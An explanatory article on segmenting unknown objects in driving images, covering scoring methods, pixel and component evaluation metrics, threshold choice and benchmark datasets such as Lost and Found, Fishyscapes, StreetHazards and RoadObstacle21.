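# Pixel-level anomaly segmentation of unknown objects in driving scenes

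## What does it mean to segment an unknown object?

Anomaly segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program scores every pixel of an image for how likely it is to belong to an object outside the classes that a recognition network has learned. Most of the research concerns driving. Driving networks learn a short list of things found in streets, but real roads also have stray animals, fallen cargo and debris. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, cite the German Insurance Association for the claim that collisions with unexpected obstacles remain a major cause of traffic accidents.

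Anomaly segmentation builds on semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as *road* or *bus*. The result is a label map the same size as the image. Researchers call the list a closed set because the network has no label for anything outside it.

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) open *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* with an example of this failure. A segmentation network that was state of the art at the time, trained without any images of tigers, labelled a tiger *person* with high confidence. They compare the effect to the blind spot in human vision, since the network fills the unfamiliar region with classes it has available. A car would presumably brake for a tiger labelled *person*, though it might then predict that the tiger will move like a pedestrian. A crate labelled *road* would be worse, because the car might not brake at all.

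### Known classes, logits and softmax

The fixed list usually comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. The team recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them in Germany, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 of the images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. The team defined 30 classes but excluded those that were too rare from evaluation. The remaining 19, which include road, building, vegetation, sky, person, car, truck and traffic light, are the known classes in most work on anomaly segmentation.

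Annotators who could not tell what a region showed gave it the label *void*, and both training and evaluation ignore void pixels. This makes the boundary of the closed set unclear. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for anomaly segmentation, that void regions are not strictly anomalies, because they appeared in the training images.

For every pixel, a segmentation network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $f(x)_k$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, and there are $K$ classes, then

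$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp f(x)_k}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp f(x)_i}.$$

The network chooses the class with the highest probability. That probability is the softmax confidence, often called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in papers.

The probabilities for each pixel always sum to one, so even a tiger's pixels have all their probability spread over the 19 classes, with none left for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 79%. If its logit rises to 5, it gets 96%. Subtracting 10 from all three logits changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. The softmax therefore discards the logits' overall level, which MaxLogit, an anomaly score based on the largest logit, retains.

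### Detecting whole unfamiliar images

Researchers first studied the problem for image classifiers, which give one label to an entire picture. They wanted to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, which do not come from the kind of data on which the model trained. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the reference point with a method that needs no extra training and flags an image when the softmax confidence falls below a threshold. The method can work because familiar images tend to get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones, even though the confidence itself can be misleading: a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. A classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave scene photographs from another dataset an average confidence of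 72%, but a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image still received higher confidence than a randomly chosen scene photograph about 95% of the time. The figure was 85% for handwritten digits against typeface characters, which are harder to separate because they look more alike, and guessing would give 50%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) changed the training itself in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Alongside its normal images, the classifier receives images from a large unrelated collection, the outliers, and learns to be unsure about them. Training minimises

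$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[H\big(\mathcal{U};\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual one and is small when the network labels known images correctly. In the second, $H$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, so the term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. Training on one broad collection of outliers is meant to produce similarly even probabilities on kinds the network never saw, and the tests used only such unseen kinds. For CIFAR-10, at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The choice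 of outliers mattered, because a classifier trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. Later work applies the idea to pixels, often by pasting foreign objects into street scenes.

### From a verdict to a map

Labeling a whole image as anomalous is of little use to a self-driving car. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) observes that an image can be anomalous in one region and ordinary everywhere else, and that a car could treat an unfamiliar object more safely if it knew where the object was. Some earlier tests on driving data did not require locating the anomaly. WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes, includes fifteen "negative images" from other settings (Chan and colleagues give a beach as an example), and the correct answer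 is to mark the entire image as OOD.

The objects that matter on a road are far smaller than that. In the road-obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, the average obstacle fills 0.10% of the picture. At the images' 1920 × 1080 resolution, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a patch about 45 pixels on each side. A single score for the whole image may hardly change when such a patch appears. Even a correct alarm would not show where the object is, which matters because a crate in the car's own lane calls for a different response from one on the verge.

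Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, define the task as finding a function

$$s:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}^{H\times W},\qquad \mathcal{X}\subseteq[0,1]^{H\times W\times 3}.$$

The input is a colour image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel. The output $s(x)$ is a score map with one real number for each pixel, and a higher number means that the pixel more probably belongs to an unknown object. A threshold $\delta$ then turns the map into a decision, because the detector flags exactly the pixels

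$$\{(i,j)\;:\;s(x)_{ij}>\delta\}.$$

The scores need not be probabilities, because only their order matters until someone chooses the threshold $\delta$. Lowering $\delta$ marks more of the unknown object as anomalous, but usually more of the ordinary street too.

The simplest such function applies the softmax baseline to each pixel separately and uses the negative of the confidence as the score. This adds almost no computation, since the segmentation network already computes the probabilities. But it can miss the tiger, because the anomaly score is low wherever the network confidently classifies the tiger's pixels as a person.

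Under this definition, a method doesn't have to name or count unknown objects, so it may mark two crates side by side as a single patch. In the related task of anomaly instance segmentation, it must also separate the individual unknown objects, and in open-set panoptic segmentation it must separate both known and unknown ones.

### Four situations that look alike

Much of the confusion in this field comes from four situations that a driving system may be unprepared for. The table gives an example of each and applies Chan and colleagues' definition of an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data.

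| Situation | Example | Does it fit a known class? | Is it an anomaly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of an unknown class | A bear in a residential street | No | Yes, wherever it stands |
| Odd example of a known class | A car in a colour absent from the training data | Yes | No |
| Road obstacle | A fallen tree or a lost crate in the lane | Sometimes | Only if it fits no known class |
| Familiar scene under domain shift | A city street lined with piles of snow | Yes | No |

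Whether a class is unknown depends on the training data as well as on the object. A cow is unknown to a network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes, but not to one that learned a class for cows. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as a situation whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so a situation stops being a corner case once the training data include it. They object to definitions by example, which tend to follow what people find difficult. One earlier scheme lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although they note that the existing Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive the car under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

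Class boundaries can also be vague. Chan and colleagues give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws, where it is unclear when a vehicle stops being a car and becomes an anomaly.

An unusual example of a known class still belongs to that class, but detectors often flag it as an anomaly. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained to detect unknown objects also gave high anomaly scores to oddly coloured cars and pedestrians in unusual clothes. Networks trained to cope with new surroundings tended to make the opposite error, giving low scores to truly unknown objects as well as to oddly coloured cars.

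Domain shift is a change in scenery, weather, camera or place between training and use. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car from continental Europe that leaves the Channel Tunnel and meets traffic driving on the left. The general theory distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the set of classes stays the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Gao and colleagues write covariate shift as $Q_X\neq P_X$ and semantic shift as $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}}\neq\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$, where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the test distribution and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes. A good system would flag the new classes and still segment the known ones correctly under a covariate shift such as snow.

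Schmidt and colleagues propose a practical way to distinguish semantic from covariate corner cases by how much of the image they affect. A semantic case usually affects part of the image, while a covariate one affects all of it. This test works for a bear and for fog, but it fails for the oddly coloured car, which is a local change with no new class.

Whether an object is a road obstacle depends on its position. Chan and colleagues made obstacle segmentation a second task in their benchmark, where the goal is to find any object on the road, known or unknown. This avoids the argument about vans and rickshaws, and it is closer to what a car needs, which is a clear road ahead. A tree that has fallen across the street is an obstacle even though it belongs to a known class, while a cow in a field beside the road is an anomaly but not an obstacle unless it moves onto the road. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026)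 argue in *LARAD* that many detectors react to unfamiliar texture and therefore struggle with everyday objects such as traffic cones and bins, which are harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane.

Anomaly segmentation and obstacle segmentation overlap heavily in practice. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A high score on their obstacle images is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a familiar object such as a bicycle lying in the lane.

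### Words for the unknown

Authors use the same words for different things. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for a rare instance within the known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and use "OoD" for objects of an unknown category. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* uses the terms in nearly the opposite way, and an atypical vehicle there is not an anomaly as long as it fits a class. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) count five research fields with closely related aims but separate names, and they allow an anomaly to result from either kind of shift.

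Below, "anomaly" and "unknown object" both mean what Chan and colleagues mean by "anomaly". An "OOD" object or pixel is one that belongs to no known class. A "road obstacle" is anything on the drivable surface. Domain shift alone never counts as an anomaly.

### What a vehicle could do with the map

Before a car can act on a score map, another part of the system has to combine it with the label map and an estimate of where the car is heading. A flagged patch in the lane ahead could make the car slow down or stop, while the same patch behind a fence might need no response. In their work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues mention two general reactions to an anomaly, which are to alert a human or to proceed under a more cautious fallback policy. Yang and colleagues want a driving system to warn the driver and hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar and cannot make a safe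 decision. A handover takes time and needs a driver who is ready, so it suits a distant object better than one that appears a few metres ahead. False alarms are also a problem because each may cause needless braking.

Detectors can also be used without such time pressure. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest running them over large amounts of recorded driving to pick out images for training and testing new perception software. Annotators could then label the unfamiliar objects, and the next network could learn them as known classes.

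## How is a pixel-level detector scored?

The pixels a detector flags depend on the threshold, so some measures summarise its performance over all thresholds, while others score it at a single threshold.

The pixel-level measures use three proportions. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. All three exclude void pixels.

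### AUROC and the rarity of anomalies

As the threshold falls, recall and the false positive rate both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AUROC as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so random guessing gives 50%.

AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, because it is computed from recall, which is a share of the anomalous pixels, and the false positive rate, which is a share of the normal pixels. If 0.12% of the pixels in a 2048 × 1024 frame are anomalous, that is about 2,500 of 2,097,152 pixels. A detector with 95% recall finds about 2,400 of them. If it also flags 1% of the normal pixels, it adds about 20,900 false positives, and its precision is about 10%. If it flags only 0.1% of the normal pixels,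 it adds about 2,100, and its precision is about 53%.

The difference matters a great deal for driving, but it barely affects AUROC. False positive rates between 0.1% and 1% cover only 0.9% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so the curve's shape there can change the area by at most 0.9 percentage points. Even the detector with 10% precision has an AUROC of at least 94%.

Published results show the same gap. On StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.3% for MaxLogit but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 10.6%. Anomalies can be even rarer in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records points instead of pixels. *ReinSeg* (2026), a study of road anomalies, evaluates 1,960 LiDAR scans containing 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. At a false positive rate of 1%, an average scan would have almost 1,000 false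 positives and about 45 anomalous points.

### Average precision and FPR95

Blum and colleagues consider ROC-based measures unsuitable for such unbalanced data and rank detectors by average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{AP}\approx\int \text{precision}\;d(\text{recall}).$$

Average precision (AP) also appears in papers as AUPR, AuPRC or AUPRC. A detector that guesses at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.12% in the example frame. A detector with an AP of 10% can therefore be far better than chance and still raise many false alarms.

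McDermott, Zhang and colleagues derive exact formulas for both areas in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen anomalous pixel, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false positive rate when the threshold is $t$, $P(s>t)$ the share of all pixels that score above $t$, and $\pi_0$ the share of normal pixels. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right],\qquad \text{AP}=1-\pi_0\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right].$$

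The only important difference is that AP divides by $P(s>t)$. In the example frame, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about 1.1% of all pixels. At that threshold, the term inside the average is 0.01 for AUROC and about 0.9 for AP.

McDermott and colleagues nevertheless reject the common claim that AP is generally the better measure when one class is rare. When a normal example scores just above an anomalous one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount whatever their scores, but raises AP more if their scores are high. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, and that where misses are worse than false alarms, a measure should give more weight to mistakes among the low scores. Missing an obstacle in the lane is usually worse than a false alarm, so AP emphasizes the wrong mistakes for safety. It still reflects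 the burden of false alarms far better than AUROC does.

*Resolving power* (2023), a paper on comparing evaluation measures, notes that the two areas rank two detectors the same way when one detector's curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere. The areas can disagree when the curves cross, and AP then favours the detector that does better at low false positive rates. The paper also warns that small samples make the precision-recall curve imprecise, especially when one class is rare. Driving datasets have millions of pixels, but pixels from the same object are hardly independent, and the obstacle track of Chan and colleagues has only 388 obstacles.

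Benchmarks usually report FPR95 alongside AP to cover the high-recall end. It is the lowest false positive rate at which the detector still catches 95% of anomalous pixels:

$$\text{FPR}_{95}=\min_{\delta}\left\{\text{FPR}(\delta)\;:\;\text{recall}(\delta)\geq 0.95\right\}.$$

FPR95 is measured at a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels, so a few objects with very low scores can raise it sharply. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, a method called LR has an FPR95 of 100% on Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, although its AP is 83.70 and it finds objects better than any other method listed. LR works with regions from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model that needs a prompt for each region, so an object without a prompt gets no region. If such objects contain more than 5% of the anomalous pixels and share the lowest possible score, any threshold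 low enough to flag them also flags the whole scene, which would explain the 100%.

### Which pixels count

AP also depends on how much of the image the benchmark scores, because this changes the share of scored pixels that are anomalous. In the obstacle track of Chan and colleagues, 0.12% of the pixels are obstacles, 39.08% are normal road, and the rest are void and not scored. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 23% on the scored pixels. If the rest of the frame counted as normal, precision at the same rates would be 10%.

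A real detector also makes more mistakes away from the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues scored a light version of PixOOD on Lost and Found. PixOOD compares image patches with stored examples of the known classes. Within the usual road region, the light version had an AP of 87.46 and an FPR95 of 1.81%. Over the full frame, its AP fell to 0.20, close to guessing, and its FPR95 rose to 70.49%. They attribute this to false alarms in the regions that the usual protocol leaves out.

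The full-frame figures may understate performance, though. The team describes the dataset's labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues write that the labels cover only the obstacles and the road surface. If so, some of the apparent false alarms could be real unknown objects beside the road.

### How pixel measures hide missed objects

AP and FPR95 weight every pixel equally, so a large object counts for more than a small one. Suppose a test set contains one object of 20,000 pixels and ten of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds only the large one detects 20,000 of 21,000 anomalous pixels, a recall of 95%, but just 1 of 11 objects. If it ranks the large object's pixels above all others, its AP is at least 95% and its FPR95 is zero, whatever scores it gives to the other ten objects.

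Real datasets have an even wider range of sizes. The obstacles in Chan and colleagues' dataset cover between 18 and 77,435 pixels, so the largest counts as much in a pixel-level measure as about 4,300 of the smallest. Obstacles that cover few pixels are often just far away, and finding them early gives a car more time to brake.

### Component measures

Chan and colleagues added measures based on components to give objects equal weight whatever their size. A component is a connected group of anomalous pixels, and pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected. Their benchmark applies a threshold to turn the score map into a yes-or-no mask, then compares the components in this mask with those in the annotators' labels.

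The usual way to compare two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. This works badly if one predicted patch covers two neighbouring objects, because each object's IoU suffers from the pixels of the other. The adjusted version, sIoU, leaves those pixels out. For a true component $k$,

$$\text{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup\hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|},$$

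where $\hat K(k)$ is the union of all predicted components that overlap $k$, and $A(k)$ contains the pixels of all other true components. Suppose two crates of 100 pixels each stand side by side, and a single predicted patch covers both, plus 10 pixels of road between them. The ordinary IoU of each crate is 100/210, or 48%. Its sIoU is 100/110, or 91%.

The benchmark counts a true component as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as missed otherwise. It judges false alarms from the other direction, using the precision of each predicted component $\hat k$:

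$$\text{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}.$$

Here $K(\hat k)$ is the union of the true components that overlap $\hat k$, and PPV stands for positive predictive value, another name for precision. The patch over the two crates has a precision of 200/210, or 95%. A predicted component is a false positive if its precision is $\tau$ or less.

With TP the number of true components found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false positives, component F1 is

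$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)+\text{FN}(\tau)+\text{FP}(\tau)}.$$

The final score is the average over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. For the detector in the eleven-object example, F1 is at most 2/(2 + 10), or 17%, compared with an AP of at least 95%.

On the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues reported an AP of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8% for maximised entropy, a method that uses outlier exposure. At $\tau=0.25$ the method found 252 of the 388 obstacles and produced 151 false components, for an F1 of 63.7. At $\tau=0.75$ it found only 141 obstacles, and F1 fell to 40.1. The average F1 over all eleven values of $\tau$ was 54.2.

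Component F1 depends somewhat on object size. If a mask is one pixel too wide on every side, an object of 100 × 100 pixels gets an sIoU of 96%, but an object of 10 × 10 pixels gets only 69% and counts as missed at the two strictest thresholds.

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in their anomaly instance segmentation benchmark, *OoDIS*, that sIoU groups anomalies together. They want a detector to distinguish the individual animals in a herd, since this helps a planner predict how the scene will change. Chan and colleagues defend the grouping, arguing that a car mainly needs to know which regions are anomalous, not how many objects they contain. Their argument is convincing for fallen cargo, but less so for animals that may run in different directions.

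*OoDIS* uses another measure that is also called AP. Each predicted object has a confidence and counts as correct if its IoU with a true object is high enough. The benchmark computes the area under the precision-recall curve for objects, then averages it over required IoUs from 50% to 95%. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, Mask2Anomaly, a detector built on the mask-based network Mask2Former, has a pixel AP of 93.22 on the obstacle track. Nekrasov and colleagues report an object-level AP of 17.23 for it on a somewhat larger set of obstacle images. The strict overlap requirement explains only part of the drop, because the object-level AP is still 28.44 when an IoU of 50% is enough.

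### Different measures, different winners

Pixel and component measures often disagree about which method is best. Shoeb and colleagues list 25 entries for the obstacle track, including these four (all figures are percentages):

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean component precision | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 53.34 | 59.08 | 57.44 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 0.10 | 57.90 | 41.20 | 43.30 |
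| UNO | 93.19 | 0.16 | 70.97 | 72.17 | 77.65 |
| LR | 92.00 | 0.20 | 62.90 | 81.90 | 78.40 |

Detectors rank differently by AP and component F1. RbA, which flags pixels that fit no known class, is first by AP but fifth by F1. LR, which scores regions by a likelihood ratio comparing their fit to outliers and to known classes, is sixth by AP and first by F1. UEM, which applies a likelihood ratio to pixels, is second by AP and thirteenth by F1.

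False components probably account for much of this. A stray patch of 60 pixels hardly changes the false positive rate over millions of pixels, but it lowers component F1 as much as a missed crate does. UEM has by far the lowest component precision of the four. LR works with whole regions, so it should produce fewer ragged fragments.

Even the component measures can rank the same method differently. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, came first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard by FPR95, component precision and mean F1, but fourth by AP and sixth by sIoU. A paper that reports only one or two of these measures can therefore make its method look better or worse than a full comparison would. Component F1 is closer to what a driver would notice, since it counts patches instead of pixels, but it depends on a single choice of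 threshold.

### Averaging images or pooling pixels

A benchmark can calculate AP for each image and average the results, or pool the pixels of all images and calculate a single AP. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over images in their Berkeley benchmark because the scores for all pixels would not fit in memory. Shoeb and colleagues pooled the pixels to reduce the influence of variation between images.

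Averaging AP over images and computing it once over all pooled pixels can give very different results. For example, a detector might rank a 20,000-pixel anomaly above every other pixel in one image, and a 100-pixel anomaly below 1,900 normal pixels in another. The AP is 100% for the first image and about 3% for the second, which average to 51%. If the large anomaly also scores higher than everything in the second image, the pooled AP is above 99%.

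Pooling can also lower the result. A detector might rank the pixels perfectly within each image but give higher scores to all pixels in dark scenes, so that ordinary road at night scores higher than a crate by day. The AP averaged over images would be 100%, even though no single threshold works for both scenes. Pooling reveals this problem, which would affect a car that uses one fixed threshold. It also counts false alarms in images without any anomaly, where AP computed for the image alone has no meaningful value.

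Neither procedure suits every purpose, and some papers report both kinds of result. *ReinSeg* pools all points for its main figures but also calculates AP for each of 19 driving sequences. It then resamples the sequences to estimate the uncertainty of the average improvement, so that one long sequence cannot dominate. The 10.6% for MaxLogit on StreetHazards is an average over images, so comparing it directly with a pooled AP from another benchmark would be misleading.

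### Choosing the threshold

Component F1 requires a mask, and a mask requires a threshold. By default, Chan and colleagues choose the one that gives the highest pixel F1 on the test set:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}(\delta)\cdot\text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta)+\text{recall}(\delta)}.$$

By default, the benchmark calculates each method's threshold from the test labels, so the threshold is tuned to the same objects on which the method is scored. The default procedure also discards very small predicted regions. Teams may submit their own masks instead.

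Chan and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters by varying it for six methods on each track. Component F1 at $\delta^*$ was usually close to the best value any threshold could give, with a largest gap of 4.1 percentage points. This result supports $\delta^*$ as a fair way to compare methods under ideal tuning, but it does not show how they would perform with a threshold chosen on other data.

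A deployed system has no such labels, so developers must set its threshold before it meets an unknown object. They can collect examples of other unusual objects, but Shoeb and colleagues point out that large labelled sets of these are rarely available. They add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, so a slightly wrong threshold can greatly change the result. AP does not measure this sensitivity because it covers all thresholds. FPR95 has a similar limitation because finding the threshold that gives 95% recall requires the test labels.

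Recent papers choose the threshold in different ways. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of anomaly detectors for driving, still reports F1 at the best threshold on the test set. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) separates objects using the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on validation images. *DriveOSS* (2026), a LiDAR benchmark, sets its threshold to reach 95% recall on validation data and keeps it fixed for the test.

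Choosing the threshold on a validation set is closer to real use, but the detector will reach the same recall on future anomalies only if they score about as high as the ones in that set. Developers could instead choose the threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate on recordings of ordinary driving, which requires no unknown objects. They would then know roughly how often the car raises a false alarm on similar roads, but not how many obstacles it misses.

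Small differences between published F1 scores also need caution. For maximised entropy on the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues report a mean F1 of 54.2 and Shoeb and colleagues report 48.51, even though their figures for AP, sIoU and component precision agree almost exactly. The gap of almost six points probably comes from the two teams averaging F1 differently.

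## Which driving datasets test it, and what counts as unknown in each?

Unknown objects rarely appear in ordinary driving footage, so researchers have to find or make test images for detectors. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 of these datasets. Some teams put real objects on real roads or collected unusual photographs from the web. Others pasted cut-out objects into street scenes, built whole scenes in a simulator, or withheld some classes of an ordinary dataset from training. The method affects how large and varied the unknown objects are, and it can leave traces in the images that a detector picks up instead of the objects' unfamiliarity.

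### Lost and Found

The oldest dataset still in wide use comes from *Lost and Found* (2016), by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, a team based mainly at the carmaker Daimler. They wanted to detect lost cargo and other small hazards with a pair of cameras. Their method compared the two images to decide whether each patch showed flat road or something rising from it, and used no list of known classes.

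The recordings come from 13 street settings in the Stuttgart area, chosen for difficulties such as uneven road profiles, distant objects and strong changes of light. They contain 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football. Annotators labelled every tenth frame of 112 video sequences, which gave 2,104 images. They outlined the obstacles precisely and the free road only coarsely, and left the rest of the scene unlabelled.

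The training part has 28 of the obstacle types and the test part has 35. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that 26 types appear in both. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a method may therefore train on most of the object types in the test part, leaving only nine new ones. The objection matters less for a detector trained only on Cityscapes, because its training data excludes the training part and it has no class for a pallet.

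Some of the obstacles in Lost and Found are children and bicycles, which belong to Cityscapes classes, so a detector that treats those classes as known loses points for recognising them correctly. Chan and colleagues removed the images containing them, along with some that had invalid labels, and call the remaining 1,043 test images LostAndFound test-NoKnown. A result reported on "Lost and Found" may come from the original test set, this cleaned version or the Fishyscapes version described below.

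The counts differ between papers. Pinggera and colleagues list 1,068 test images, while Chan and colleagues list 1,203. Bogdoll and colleagues count 42 types of object instead of 37. Chan and colleagues count 9, probably referring to the test objects missing from the training set, of which there are also 9.

There are also fewer distinct scenes than images, because the images are video frames and some show the same obstacle in the same street at almost the same distance.

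### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes for networks trained on Cityscapes, and it has three parts.

Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes validation images with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection. The objects belong to 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cow, sofa, boat and bottle. Cityscapes scenes are not very diverse, so the team could be sure that no cow or sofa was already in the picture. They chose each object's size and position at random, although mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. Objects can appear almost anywhere except on the recording car, because the team wanted every other pixel to have a similar chance of being anomalous.

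The Static test set has 1,000 images with hidden labels, and a public validation set has 30 images with different objects. Since the original Cityscapes images are public, someone could cheat by comparing each test image with its original to find the pasted object. Blum and colleagues added artificial fog to some of the images to prevent this.

Fishyscapes Web uses the same approach with objects from the internet. A script searches for recently uploaded pictures with a transparent background, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The team planned to create a new version every three months, and it keeps the images private. Entrants submit a program instead of predictions, so the team can run older programs on objects uploaded after those programs were built.

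Fishyscapes Lost and Found consists of 100 public and 275 hidden images from the older Lost and Found dataset, with the two sets taken at separate locations. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children and bicycles. They also labelled the whole frame because they thought the original labels made the task too easy, since a small object differs clearly in texture from the road around it, while a building is harder to tell from an anomaly. They marked anything in the background that fits no Cityscapes class as void, which avoids the uncertainty about false alarms in de Martino and colleagues' full-frame test of PixOOD.

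### StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues combined a simulated and a real dataset into one benchmark, Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS). Neither dataset uses the Cityscapes classes, and each has its own training images.

StreetHazards consists of images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its 5,125 training images come from three virtual towns and its 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and none of these images contain anomalies. The 1,500 test images come from a fifth and sixth town, the only towns that contain unknown objects. These objects are 250 different 3D models, including kangaroos, bathtubs, grandfather clocks, submarines and a pirate ship.

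The network learns 12 classes, including *vehicle*, but the list of anomalies includes fire trucks, military trucks and motorcycles. By Chan and colleagues' definition, a fire truck should not count as an anomaly here, and a network that confidently labels it *vehicle* is arguably correct.

BDD-Anomaly uses real images from BDD100K, a large set of American driving scenes with varied weather and times of day. Hendrycks and colleagues chose three of its 18 segmentation classes as unknowns, motorcycle, bicycle and train, and moved every image containing one of them to the test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. BDD100K as a whole contains 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains, so BDD-Anomaly probably mostly tests whether a detector notices two-wheeled vehicles.

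Withholding classes needs no new labels, but the result depends on which classes the researchers choose. A withheld train, for example, looks much like a bus, which remains a known class. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a later dataset, Vistas-NP, which avoids such pairs by withholding all classes of people. It has 11,167 test images, far more than any other set in their survey, but pedestrians are an ordinary sight on a street.

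### RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21

For the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, Chan and colleagues returned to real objects and the 19 Cityscapes classes. The benchmark has two datasets, one for each task.

RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track, has 100 test images from the web, each of a different scene. They show 26 types of unknown object, including elephants, rickshaws, carriages, a tent and a piano. The objects can appear anywhere in the image, and nobody placed them there for the benchmark. The team labelled background features such as mountains, water and street lights as void because they fit no Cityscapes class but are not unexpected hazards for a driver. At least three people reviewed each labelled image.

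The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are much larger than those in the other real datasets. They fill 13.83% of the pixels, and the largest covers about 42% of its frame. The source of the images probably explains this, because people tend to take and share pictures of an elephant on a road when it is close, whereas a car would need to detect it much earlier.

RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track, has 327 test images with 31 types of object. Chan and colleagues took 222 for the benchmark, and the other 105 came from an earlier project. They placed the objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland and photographed them at different distances. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but the team left these out of its own experiments. The total varies across later papers.

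The road is also more varied than in Lost and Found. It may be gravel, brick, cracked asphalt, or wet and reflecting the sun. The team labelled every visible part of the road surface as normal, so a detector that flags whatever looks unlike Cityscapes asphalt will raise false alarms here.

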